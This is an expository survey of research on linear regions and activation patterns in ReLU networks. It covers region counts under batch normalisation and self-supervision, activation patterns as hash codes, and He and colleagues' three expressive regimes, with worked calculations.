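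After image classifiers with three layers of 32 neurons were trained on MNIST for five epochs, an average of 2,140 of the 10,000 test images fell in the same linear region as some training image if the network had a skip connection, and 3,201 if it did not. Test accuracy was slightly higher with the connection, at 94.4% against 93.9%, so dividing the input space more finely did not visibly reduce accuracy.

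#### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation takes each neuron's weighted sum, subtracts its average over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. The neuron then switches on or off where its original sum is −β/γ standard deviations from the average. Since β starts at zero, every first-layer boundary initially passes through the batch's average input, whatever the neuron's bias.

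In *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted the linear regions in a square around the data after 100 epochs. Each dataset had 200 examples with two inputs.

| Data | Hidden layers | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | Three of 128 | 29,351 | 161,100 |
| Crescents | Three of 64 | 5,868 | 30,434 |
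| Uniformly random points | Five of 32 | 2,617 | 38,255 |

After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics, and batch normalisation is then equivalent to changing the weights and biases. A network without it could therefore compute the same function, so the increase does not come from a larger representational capacity.

In a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained on the ring data, the square contained 2,238 regions without normalisation and 6,552 with it. For almost any weights, 128 lines divide the whole plane into exactly 8,257 regions, so normalisation cannot have increased the total. It added regions to the square by moving crossings between lines into it. Qi and colleagues calculate that such crossings account for at least 80% of the difference in every single-layer comparison. Deeper networks have no fixed total, so normalisation may create new regions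 in them as well as move existing ones.

The evidence is less direct for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. With normalisation, region boundaries lay closer to the centre of the data, and two-dimensional slices contained more regions.

Researchers can also directly encourage boundaries to form near the data. Inside one region, the distance from an example to a neuron's boundary is the size of the neuron's weighted sum, including the bias, divided by the length of that sum's gradient. In *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) therefore penalised large sums early in training and gradually relaxed the penalty. This increased the exact region count on small artificial datasets, both with and without batch normalisation. On ImageNet, accuracy rose faster at first than without the penalty, but final accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. Having many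 regions near the data early in training seems to speed up learning more than it improves the final classifier.

#### Training without labels

Self-supervised methods train a network to give similar internal representations to two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops. Contrastive methods, unlike self-distillation methods, also push the representations of different images apart. Muthivhi and van Zyl compared both kinds with supervised training over 100 epochs, using the same main network for each dataset.

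| Method | Regions, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | Regions, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| Triplet loss (supervised) | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SimCLR (contrastive) | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo (contrastive) | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam (self-distillation) | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
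| BYOL (self-distillation) | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised networks need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy, but part of the difference arises because their self-supervised networks were less accurate. In their closest match on MNIST, a supervised contrastive network had about 7,200 regions when it reached 83.7% accuracy, while the self-supervised SimCLR had 4,297 at 83.5%. The number of regions also predicts accuracy poorly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the triplet network was more accurate than the ordinary classifier but had about half as many regions, and MoCo was the least accurate network even though it had more than four times as many regions as SimCLR.

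The number of linear regions in self-supervised networks fell early in training and then tended to recover, more strongly for contrastive methods. Muthivhi and van Zyl give conflicting descriptions of the counts for supervised networks. Their main text describes a rapid rise followed by a slight decline from about epoch 20, but a figure caption describes a slight decrease followed by a rapid rise.

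They also caused a collapse deliberately by removing SimSiam's prediction head, a component that helps to stop the network from giving every image the same representation. Only about 5% of the initial regions remained after about 150 updates. The spread of the representations began to decline steadily only at about update 400, so the collapse was visible earlier in the region count. As in the proposed explanation for random labels, a nearly constant output was an easy way to reduce the loss, and the network lost regions as its output became nearly constant.

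### Close to the training examples

The total number of linear regions in a square or slice of input space can rise during training while the number near each example falls. In 2018, Roman Novak and colleagues found that trained networks are especially robust to small input changes near their training data, as Muthivhi and van Zyl note. Humayun and colleagues tracked the density of region boundaries near examples through much longer training than most region-counting studies used.

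In one experiment, Humayun and colleagues trained a four-layer network of width 200 on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 updates, with 200 images per batch. The density of boundaries between linear regions around the images fell, rose and then fell again from about update 10,000, or roughly 2,000 epochs. In this final phase, the region boundaries moved away from the training images and gathered around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The researchers visualized this by computing the exact regions on a plane through three of the training images.

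The second fall coincided with greater resistance to adversarial examples. Humayun and colleagues connect this delayed gain in robustness with grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They saw similar behaviour in convolutional networks and in a small language model, but not in networks with batch normalisation. The exception fits the evidence that normalisation keeps boundaries close to the data.

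Patel and Montúfar reproduce the late drop and offer a partial explanation. They prove that networks whose internal features vary in only a few independent directions near the data have lower local complexity. The ranks of the weight matrices, which training can reduce, also limit local complexity. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, typically lowers it. The paper also shows that local complexity puts an upper bound on how much the output varies over the data, so a network with few boundaries near its examples would tend to respond less to small changes in them.

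These results are compatible with the rising totals on random labels. In the experiment with 200 random points, the number of linear regions over the whole square was still growing after 350,000 updates. That total includes the areas between points with opposite labels, where the network needs boundaries to separate the classes. If regions move away from the examples and towards these areas late in training, the total could stay the same or even increase.

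Experiments in reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and error, show how much the result can depend on where regions are counted. According to Patel and Montúfar, a 2022 study by Setareh Cohan and colleagues found that region density decreases along the paths a network follows through its environment. Qi and colleagues say the same study found moderate growth in complexity. Both accounts can be true if the paths change during training, since a longer path can cross more regions in total but fewer per unit of length.

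Even an exact count in the right place gives every region equal weight. Matteo Gamba and colleagues found in 2022 that many neighbouring regions in trained networks compute almost the same linear function, according to the survey of the field in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026). Plate and colleagues used this redundancy to shrink networks, removing or merging neurons that were almost always off or switched in similar patterns. In a chemical process design problem, the reduced networks cut computing time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference. Many of the regions in a trained network may therefore add little to what it can do.

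## Experiments on whether each training example has its own activation pattern

In 2021, He and colleagues recorded each example's activation pattern in a range of image classifiers, rather than counting all of a network's regions. After training, nearly every example had a unique pattern, and examples of the same class tended to have similar patterns. They later sorted networks into three expressive regimes based on these experiments.

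A network with random weights often gives every example its own activation pattern too, so the first finding is weak evidence of learning. The similarity within classes is more closely tied to what the network has learned.

### Activation patterns as hash codes

A hash function turns an item, such as a file or a picture, into a short string called a hash code, which software can use to look the item up. A collision occurs when two different items have the same code, and a good hash function produces few collisions. For image search, similar pictures should also have similar codes. Some researchers train networks specifically to produce such codes. He et al. argue that ordinary classifiers already do so as a by-product, with the activation pattern as the code.

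Suppose a network with four hidden neurons has been trained on ten pictures:

| Class | Activation patterns of its five pictures |
|---|---|
| Cat | 1100, 1100, 1110, 1101, 0111 |
| Dog | 0011, 0011, 0011, 1011, 0001 |

There are seven distinct patterns, so the redundancy ratio is (10 − 7)/10 = 0.3. In their conclusion, He and colleagues describe this ratio as the share of pictures that have the same pattern as another picture, but that share is 0.5 in this example.

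Categorisation accuracy measures how well a simple algorithm recovers the classes from the patterns alone. One such algorithm gives each picture the class of the picture whose pattern is nearest in Hamming distance, the number of digits in which two patterns differ. It gets nine of the ten pictures right, missing only the cat with pattern 0111, which is one digit away from three dogs and at least two from every other cat. Shuffling the labels among the pictures would leave the redundancy ratio at 0.3 but would usually lower the categorisation accuracy.

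He and colleagues used three algorithms. K-nearest neighbours (K-NN) assigns the most common label among the closest training patterns, and logistic regression learns a weight for every digit. K-means sorts the patterns into as many clusters as there are classes without using labels. Each cluster then receives the label that gives the highest accuracy.

For five convolutional networks trained on MNIST, K-NN on the patterns was 98.6% to 99.5% accurate. K-means did about as well on four of them but reached only 69.9% on the fifth, a DenseNet. On CIFAR-10, logistic regression on the patterns came close to the networks' own test accuracy:

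| Network | Accuracy of the network itself | Accuracy of logistic regression on its patterns |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.4% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 90.4% | 88.8% |
| ResNet-32 | 90.5% | 89.1% |

Redundancy was almost zero in all of these networks. Large convolutional networks have so many neurons that even two very similar photographs are likely to differ in at least one digit, so smaller networks are a more informative test.

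### Model size

He and colleagues trained 115 networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, five at each of 23 widths from 3 to 100. On CIFAR-10, they trained 200 networks with five hidden layers, ten at each of 20 widths from 10 to 200. As width increased, redundancy fell from nearly 1 to almost 0 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it fell from only about 0.1 for the training images and 0.04 for the test images to almost 0.

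Much of this follows from the number of possible patterns. Three neurons can produce at most eight patterns, so their redundancy ratio on the 60,000 MNIST training images must be at least 0.9998. Ten neurons can produce at most 1,024, which puts the minimum at 0.98. The possible patterns outnumber the images only once there are 16 neurons. The narrowest CIFAR-10 network has 50 neurons in total, which helps explain why its redundancy starts so much lower.

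Beyond that point, collisions disappear quickly. If 20 neurons switched on and off like independent fair coins, about 3% of the 60,000 images would repeat an earlier pattern. With 30 neurons, only about two images would. Real neurons are neither independent nor evenly balanced, so a real layer needs more of them, but a width of 100 is more than enough.

The ratio also depends on the number of examples tested. For a fixed network, adding examples drawn from the same source raises the expected redundancy or leaves it unchanged, because each new example has more patterns it could match. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and this difference in number could by itself explain why the narrowest networks had higher redundancy on the training images.

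Categorisation accuracy also rose with width. On MNIST it started at about 25%, and K-NN and logistic regression ended above 90%. On CIFAR-10 it started between 32% and 45%, and the same two algorithms ended at around 50%, similar to the networks' accuracy. He and colleagues report about 70% for K-means on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 figure is hard to reconcile with their experiment on sample size, in which K-means reached only about 40%.

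He and colleagues did not vary depth as a controlled factor. They explain that networks of different depths need quite different training procedures, especially different training times, so it is hard to change depth while holding everything else fixed.

### Training time

To study training time, He and colleagues evaluated 810 models. These were probably checkpoints of 55 separately trained networks, since 14 checkpoints from each of 15 MNIST runs and 15 from each of 40 CIFAR-10 runs add up to 810. The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 40, 50 or 60 neurons and trained for up to 2,000 epochs. The CIFAR-10 networks had five layers of 10, 20, 40 or 80 neurons and trained for up to 200 epochs.

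Redundancy fell and categorisation accuracy rose during training. On CIFAR-10, however, the learning rate started at 0.01 and dropped tenfold every 20 epochs. After epoch 100 it was at most a hundred-thousandth of its starting value, so the networks could hardly have changed much in the second half of training, whatever their capacity.

#### The untrained network

The MNIST networks had almost no redundancy before training. If redundancy fell steadily from the first checkpoint, taken after epoch 1, it must have risen during the first epoch. That would fit the early dip in region counts that Qi and colleagues recorded in some of their networks.

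*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) gives a formula that explains why random weights separate examples so well. In a single hidden layer with normally distributed weights and biases, each neuron's boundary is a random hyperplane, which separates two inputs with probability φ/π. Here φ is the angle between the inputs after each is extended by one constant coordinate for the bias. When φ is 30 degrees, this probability is 1/6, so the chance that no neuron separates the two inputs is (5/6)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 9,000, with 50 neurons and about 1 in 80 million with 100.

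The same formula casts doubt on part of He and colleagues' explanation for poor categorisation in untrained networks. They argue that a random network may give completely different predictions for inputs in neighbouring regions. But categorisation accuracy does not use the network's predictions, and in an untrained layer, inputs separated by a small angle have similar patterns on average. The patterns therefore preserve some of the similarity between the original images, but the labels have not influenced them. Two photographs of different animals against the same background may have closer patterns than two photographs of the same animal.

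#### Separation is not enough to fit labels

Giving each training example its own activation pattern does not guarantee that a network can fit even the training labels, as the four-point exclusive-or example showed. Chaudhari and Moura study networks in which training adjusts only the hidden neurons' biases. The gradient then depends on an input only through its activation pattern, so two inputs with identical patterns receive identical updates. As long as no pattern changes, training is equivalent to fitting a linear function of the patterns' digits. Training can then reach arbitrary targets only if the patterns are linearly independent, meaning that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others.

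A layer of 100 neurons can have at most 100 linearly independent activation patterns. It may give each of the 60,000 MNIST images a different pattern, but if those patterns stay fixed, this kind of training can fit arbitrary targets on at most 100 images. Fitting arbitrary targets on more images requires some neurons to switch between active and inactive.

Chaudhari and Moura prove that over a fixed training time, the share of neurons that switch on or off for any training input is, with high probability, at most proportional to 1/√width. Their result covers only bias training in one hidden layer. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) reports an experiment with ordinary gradient descent on MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5, in which the examples' activation patterns kept switching late in training, while the loss was converging.

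### Sample size

He and colleagues next trained 210 networks on between 10 and 60,000 MNIST images and 480 networks on between 10 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the same network widths as before. They fixed the number of updates rather than epochs, because an epoch contains more updates when the training set is larger.

Networks trained on more images had lower redundancy on both the training sample and the test set. Categorisation accuracy on the test set also rose, from 10% to 45% for K-NN and from 15% to 45% for logistic regression. Part of that rise may be unrelated to the network, because K-NN will do badly if it has only ten training patterns to compare a test image with, however good the patterns are.

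The fall in redundancy is more surprising, since a larger sample offers more chances for collisions. He and colleagues suggest that more data also leads the network to divide the input space more finely, and they conclude that this outweighs the added chances for collisions. The test set's size never changes, so only the finer division affects it, which would explain why redundancy fell there too.

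The result for untrained networks suggests another explanation. MNIST networks of these widths separate nearly all images before training, so if they have high redundancy after training on a few images, training must have merged patterns that were originally different. This is plausible because the number of updates is fixed, so networks trained on fewer images use each one more often. With ten images, every update can use all of them, while with 60,000 images and batches of 128, each image appears in about one update in 469. More data might therefore reduce redundancy by preventing the network from adapting too closely to a few images. Tracking redundancy from initialisation at each sample size could distinguish the two explanations.

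### Patterns in individual layers

He and colleagues also examined each layer of a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 40 neurons per layer. The first layer's patterns had almost no redundancy throughout training, but their categorisation accuracy was relatively poor. In later layers, more images shared a pattern and categorisation improved. The last layer's patterns gave about the same accuracy as those of the whole network.

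Combining the patterns of several layers never increases redundancy, because extra digits can split a group of images but never merge two groups. The first layer's near-zero redundancy therefore guarantees near-zero redundancy for the whole network, even if later layers give many images the same pattern.

He and colleagues use the term goodness-of-hash for the combination of low redundancy and high categorisation accuracy, but across the layers of this network one improved as the other worsened. They suggest that gathering the data into fewer cells from layer to layer helps the network generalise. Huchette and colleagues cite two 2020 studies by Francesco Craighero and colleagues that also found fewer distinct activation patterns in later layers.

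### Region size and random inputs

To measure the size of the regions that contain data, He and colleagues introduced the average stochastic activation diameter. For each region, they choose a random direction and find the longest line segment in that direction that fits inside the region. They average this length over the regions that contain data, in practice using 600 test images. Wider networks had smaller average diameters.

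They proposed that training shrinks the regions near the data but changes distant regions little. They report that the diameters of regions around MNIST images were more concentrated after 500 epochs than after 10, and that they clustered at lower values than the diameters around random inputs. They say these results fully support the hypothesis, but the comparison with random inputs uses a network at a single stage of training, so it cannot show whether distant regions changed over time.

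Other evidence appears to suggest the opposite. In *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) bounded the number of regions that reach into a small sphere around each data point, recalculating the bound every two epochs. Huchette and colleagues report that Zhu, Lin and Tang saw region boundaries move away from the training data. Humayun and colleagues later saw the same movement after very long training.

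The findings may be compatible, because they concern different distances. A region can become shorter in most directions while the example inside it ends up farther from the nearest boundary. Timing may also matter, because the density of boundaries near an example can both rise and fall during training. Small regions are not always a good sign. According to Huchette and colleagues, Craighero's team found that networks often misclassified inputs in smaller regions and correctly classified those in larger ones.

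#### Random points near the origin

He et al. also tested MNIST networks on random points, and more than 80% of the points repeated an activation pattern already in use. They conclude that the separation of examples does not extend beyond the kind of data the network was trained on.

The location of the random points may partly explain this. He and colleagues drew them from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, which represents an all-black image, and considered their scale comparable to that of the images. But an image of a digit with 100 fully white pixels is at a distance of 10 from the origin. A random point in the ball has a length of almost exactly 1, and its contribution to a neuron's weighted sum is typically only about 1/28 of the length of the weight vector. Unless the bias is equally small, the bias determines whether the neuron is on, and the neuron is in the same state for most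 of the points. Random points as far from the origin as real images would be a fairer comparison.

### Noisy labels, random images and regularisation

Replacing 10%, 20% or 30% of the MNIST training labels with random ones made redundancy and categorisation accuracy somewhat worse, but the overall behaviour remained. He et al. take this as a sign that the structure of the images can organise the activation patterns. However, most labels were still correct, so the experiment does not show what happens when a network can only memorise.

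He and colleagues tried to train a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on images of pure noise, but its training accuracy only rose from 10.9% at the start to 11.2% after 500 epochs. They therefore could not study the activation patterns of a network that had fitted such data.

They also tested batch normalisation, weight decay and gradient clipping (which limits the size of each update) in 345 MNIST networks. These techniques affected redundancy and categorisation less than width, training time or sample size did. They tested only one strength of weight decay and one clipping limit, so other settings might have had larger effects.

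### Similar experiments by other researchers

In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) had independently found a similar separation. Even in simple MNIST networks, fewer than 1% of the images shared a region with another image.

They then asked how different the regions really were. Within its region, each image has its own linear formula for each of the ten output classes. Sattelberg and colleagues grouped the formulas from the training images into clusters, replaced each test image's formulas with the nearest cluster averages, and measured accuracy again:

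| Network | Original accuracy | 1 formula per class | 10 per class | 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 128 | 96.0% | 86.8% | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| Small convolutional network | 98.1% | 67.7% | 86.4% | 95.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 99.1% | 9.7% | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 89.8% |

In the Inception network, ten formulas per class were enough for 96.6% accuracy, even though almost every image had its own region. The number of distinct activation patterns therefore clearly overstates how many different things a network does with its examples. Using so few formulas did not compress the network, since it still had to process each image to find them.

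#### Patterns without ReLU

*The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive follow-up. The networks studied by He and colleagues had ReLU-like activations, but many newer networks use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which have no linear regions. Göring and colleagues instead recorded whether each neuron's output was positive or negative. For a ReLU network, this gives the usual activation pattern.

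The experiments used 540 models trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including fully connected networks, ResNets and vision transformers with four activation functions. When the networks were large enough, k-nearest neighbours (K-NN) applied to the last hidden layer's activation patterns was about as accurate as the full model.

They also varied depth, training 353 models of different widths and depths on CIFAR-10. In narrow or shallow networks, K-NN on the patterns had a noticeably different error rate from the network. The gap fell below three percentage points only when the network was both wide and deep enough. They adjusted the learning rate to the network's size and usually stopped training once training accuracy reached a set level, so the training procedure was not identical across models.

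Their explanation starts from the output layer, which adds up the last hidden layer's values. If each neuron's value is replaced by that neuron's average positive or negative value, according to its sign, the sum depends only on the activation pattern. The rest of the original sum comes from the values' deviations from these averages. When neurons tend to favour the right class and their deviations are roughly independent, the part that depends on the pattern grows in proportion to the layer's width, while the part from the deviations grows only in proportion to the square root of the width.

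On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a classifier that used only the first part agreed with the full network on fewer than 35% of test images when the network had one hidden layer, whatever its width. With six layers of at least 64 neurons, it agreed on more than 90%.

#### Changing the patterns

Göring and colleagues tested whether networks depend on these patterns by disrupting them. Flipping the signs of 20% of the hidden neurons reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level. Replacing the size of every hidden value with a random number, while keeping its sign, left ResNets with 93% to 95% accuracy. Fully connected networks lost about 2 percentage points with the tanh activation function and 32 to 36 with the others.

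The two tests differ in severity. When the researchers randomised the sizes, they restored the correct signs at every layer, but when they flipped signs, the errors spread through the network uncorrected. In a ReLU network, flipping a sign also creates negative outputs, which a ReLU can never produce. The results show that the correct signs preserve much of the classification, but not how much more signs matter than sizes when both are damaged equally.

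Another experiment shows that a network can give its training examples dissimilar patterns and still generalize poorly. Göring and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed apart the patterns of examples from the same class. A network with eight layers of 1,024 neurons still reached 97% training accuracy on SVHN, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with about 83% for an ordinary network of the same size. The dissimilar patterns may not be the only cause of this drop, because the penalty may also have disrupted other useful properties.

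Göring and colleagues worked with small images, as He and colleagues had, and they leave language models and larger image collections to future work.

### Using the patterns

According to Huchette and colleagues, Wuyang Chen and colleagues ranked untrained networks to choose an architecture, partly by how many linear regions a sample of training inputs falls into. This number is the m in the redundancy ratio, so separation at initialisation, before any learning, may help to predict which architectures will train well.

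Other methods use the distances between patterns. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses them to detect inputs unlike the training data. The method groups the training examples of each class by the Hamming distance between their patterns and records the range of values that every monitored neuron takes in each group. A new input gets a higher anomaly score the more of its values fall outside the ranges of the best-matching group. In convolutional networks, the method replaces the on-or-off digits with the fraction of image positions at which each feature is active, because the full pattern changes too easily when an object moves.

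*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) ranks training examples by the Hamming distance between their activation patterns and the input's to guess which training labels a prediction depends on. It then searches the closest examples first. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) estimates the most likely patterns for each MNIST class from the mean and covariance of its images, and checks how many test images have one of those patterns.

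Hamming distance is easiest to interpret in a network with one hidden layer, where it equals the number of neuron boundaries between two inputs. A straight path crosses each boundary at most once, so the distance from the starting pattern never decreases along it. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the distance can decrease in networks with two or more hidden layers. In the two-layer tent-map network, moving the input from 0.1 to 0.6 switches two neurons, but continuing to 0.9 switches one of them back. The pattern at 0.9 is then closer to the starting pattern than the pattern at 0.6 is, although the input is farther away.

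## The under-, critically- and sufficiently-expressive regimes

He and colleagues summarised their experiments in what they call an activation hash phase chart, which sorts networks into three regimes. They describe the chart only in words, although its name suggests a plot like the phase diagram of water, which shows the temperatures and pressures at which water is solid, liquid or gas. They say that the thresholds between the regimes are unknown.

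### The definitions

The chart's axes are model size, training time, sample size and goodness-of-hash, which combines the redundancy ratio and categorisation accuracy. Each definition covers how good the activation patterns are and how they respond to the other three quantities:

| Regime | Redundancy and categorisation | Response to model size, training time and sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Under-expressive | Redundancy well above zero, accuracy well below 100% | Both correlate significantly with all three |
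| Critically-expressive | Between the other two regimes | Both change considerably, but the correlations are insignificant |
| Sufficiently-expressive | Redundancy almost zero, accuracy "fairly good" | Hardly any change |

He and colleagues place many common uses of deep learning, especially classification, in the sufficiently-expressive regime. They distinguish their regimes from the under-, critically- and over-parameterised regimes of Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues, which concern the function from inputs to outputs.

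The paper calls both correlations in the under-expressive regime positive. Taken literally, this means redundancy rises with model size, but the paper's plots show it falling. "Positive" must mean that both properties improve, since the paper states elsewhere that larger models, longer training and more data strengthen them.

Among the MNIST networks with one hidden layer, one with three neurons is clearly under-expressive. It can give 60,000 images at most eight patterns, and its categorisation accuracy is about 25%. A network with 100 neurons is sufficiently expressive, with almost no redundancy and a K-NN accuracy above 90%.

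A width of 20 is a plausible example of the critically-expressive regime. A layer of this width has about a million conceivable patterns, but *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (Mouton and Davel, 2022) found far fewer distinct patterns in the first layer than training images. At a width of 100, nearly every image had its own pattern.

### Networks that fit none of the definitions

An untrained MNIST network with 50 neurons has almost no redundancy, so it is not under-expressive, but its categorisation is too poor for the sufficiently-expressive regime. The widest five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 are also hard to assign to a regime. Their redundancy is almost zero and their K-NN accuracy is around 50%, which is far below 100% but close to the accuracy of the networks' own predictions.

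The second half of each definition can't be applied to a single network, because a correlation can't be calculated from just one. To find out which regime a network belongs to, someone would have to train others with slightly different sizes, training times and sample sizes. Whether the resulting correlation is significant depends partly on how many networks they train.

The middle regime is especially unclear. If redundancy falls steadily and considerably as width grows, the two are strongly correlated. For the correlation to disappear while redundancy still changes considerably, redundancy would have to rise and fall with width or vary a lot between random initializations, but He and colleagues describe mostly steady trends.

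Very narrow networks do not fit the definition of the under-expressive regime. A layer of three neurons can produce at most eight patterns however long it trains, and more data only raises its minimum redundancy, from 20% for ten images to almost 100% for 60,000. He and colleagues did not encounter this problem because their experiments on training time and sample size used at least 40 neurons.

### A baseline with equally likely patterns

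A simple calculation roughly illustrates where a boundary could lie, though it does not model a trained network. Suppose one layer has w neurons, all M = 2ʷ patterns are equally likely, and each of n examples receives its pattern independently.

The chance that a given example misses a given pattern is 1 − 1/M, so the chance that all n examples miss it is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ. The pattern therefore occurs at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ. Adding this up over all M patterns gives the expected number of distinct patterns:

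M(1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ)

The expected redundancy ratio is one minus this number divided by n.

| Width | Conceivable patterns | Expected redundancy, 60,000 examples | Expected redundancy, 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 98.3% | 24.3% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 93.2% | 7.0% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.8% | 0.03% |
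| 22 | 4,194,304 | 0.7% | 0.01% |

The 98.3% figure is also the strict minimum for a width of 10. When the patterns greatly outnumber the examples, redundancy is close to n/2M, so each extra neuron halves it.

Doubling the number of examples moves the whole transition up by one neuron. Redundancy falls from 90% to 1% over about nine neurons whatever the sample size, so the change is gradual even in this idealised case.

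### Real patterns are far from equally likely

For a given number of possible patterns, expected redundancy is lowest when all patterns are equally likely. Shifting probability from a rare pattern to a common one lowers the rare pattern's chance of appearing more than it raises the common one's. Any unevenness in the probabilities therefore moves the transition to larger widths.

For example, suppose neurons are independent but each is on for only 20% of images. Two images then agree on a given neuron with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, instead of 0.5. About 36 of these neurons make matching pairs as rare as 20 evenly balanced neurons do.

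Some neurons do not help to separate the examples. Fengxiang He and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Abhinav Kumar, Thiago Serra and Srikumar Ramalingam that a large proportion of the ReLU neurons in a trained network are either on for every training example or off for every one.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the narrowest networks had five layers of ten neurons, so they had 2⁵⁰ conceivable patterns. If these were equally likely, the 50,000 training images would almost certainly all have different patterns. The measured redundancy was about 10% on the training images and about 4% on the 10,000 test images. The formula gives these values for 18 and 17 neurons, respectively. By this measure, the 50 neurons separated the images about as well as 17 or 18 neurons would if all their patterns were equally likely.

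Mouton and Davel found an extreme case in the fifth layer of a ten-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer. One pattern covered 3,221 images of the digit 3 and four unusual images of the digit 5. If all patterns were equally likely, the average would be about one image for every 19 patterns.

This unevenness seems to be common. *Resolution and Relevance Trade-offs in Deep Learning* (Song, Marsili and Jo, 2017) found that the frequencies of hidden-layer states follow power laws, with a few very common states and many rare ones. *Scale-invariant representation of machine learning* (2021) extends the explanation to supervised learning. It argues that, among groupings of examples that give the same accuracy, power laws correspond to the highest-entropy distributions.

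### How training time and sample size interact

Model size, training time and sample size may affect one another, so a boundary between regimes would be a surface in three dimensions. He and colleagues varied width and training time together, and width and sample size together, but never all three, so their results cannot show, for instance, whether a network trained on more data needs more updates to reach the same regime.

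Longer training and more data don't always improve the patterns either. In the random-label experiments of Qi and colleagues, the network trained on 10,000 points lost so many regions that its final redundancy must have been at least 99.6%. The same architecture trained on 200 points had more than enough regions to separate them all.

The run with 5,000 points shows that longer training does not guarantee low redundancy either. The region counts imply that redundancy was at least 77% before training, 98% at epoch 1,000 and 88% at epoch 50,000. The chart might still describe tasks with learnable labels, but it would then need a separate axis for task difficulty.

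Patel and Montúfar note that a network's regions hardly change during training in the kernel regime, where the weights stay close to their initial values. Such a network could keep both its low redundancy and its poor categorisation, so stability alone is not evidence that a network is sufficiently expressive.

### Tuning, diagnosis and algorithm design

He and colleagues say the chart can help choose training settings, diagnose problems and design new algorithms, but they do not test these uses.

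#### Tuning

Widening a network until redundancy is near zero and categorisation accuracy stops rising may be of limited use as a tuning rule. Untrained networks can already have near-zero redundancy, and tracking categorisation accuracy may add little to measuring the network's own test accuracy, which is easier.

Another measure based on activation patterns may be more useful. According to *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026), an earlier study measured how the patterns of different examples diverge during training. This divergence correlated with overfitting and underfitting, and the study used it to choose the strength of weight decay. He and colleagues tried only one strength, so their results cannot support a similar rule for choosing it.

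Dhayalkar (2025), in *Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs*, proposed entropy as a way to judge whether a network is under- or over-expressive for its task. If region i contains a share pᵢ of the inputs, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

The entropy equals ln N when N regions contain equal numbers of examples, and is lower when some contain more than others. Unlike the redundancy ratio, it accounts for how many examples each pattern covers. Dhayalkar suggests that widening a network has little benefit once the entropy stops rising.

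The entropy may stop rising because the sample is too small. Dhayalkar measured it on a grid of 10,000 points, where it cannot exceed ln 10,000, or about 9.21. As width increased, the number of occupied regions rose from 8 to 9,998, and the entropy levelled off at 9.21. By then almost every grid point had its own region, so the measurement could not have detected any further growth. The redundancy ratio has the same limitation, because it cannot fall below zero.

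#### Diagnosis

Redundancy can be high because a network has too few neurons, because many of them never switch, or because training has merged patterns that were originally different. Comparing the trained network with its initial state would help tell these causes apart.

A network can classify well despite high redundancy, especially if the redundancy is in a single layer. In the deeper MNIST networks of width 100, Mouton and Davel found only one or two patterns per class in the last few layers. This is a redundancy above 99.9%, yet these networks reached a test accuracy of about 98%. In networks of width 20, samples shared many first-layer patterns, including some across classes. Mouton and Davel still report 100% training accuracy for all of these networks, and test accuracies of about 95% to 96%.

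Categorisation looks more promising for diagnosis. Göring and colleagues measured the share of each training example's five nearest neighbours, by Hamming distance, that belonged to the same class as the example. Across fully connected networks of many sizes on SVHN, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with test accuracy, and calculating the share requires no test data. But small networks tend to score low on both measures, so the correlation may be weaker among networks of similar size.

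#### Algorithm design

*Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) trains the last layer's activation patterns directly, without labels. Göring and colleagues describe its aim as making the network more expressive and improving later classification and retrieval. Such a method needs a measure of good patterns, but not a division into regimes.

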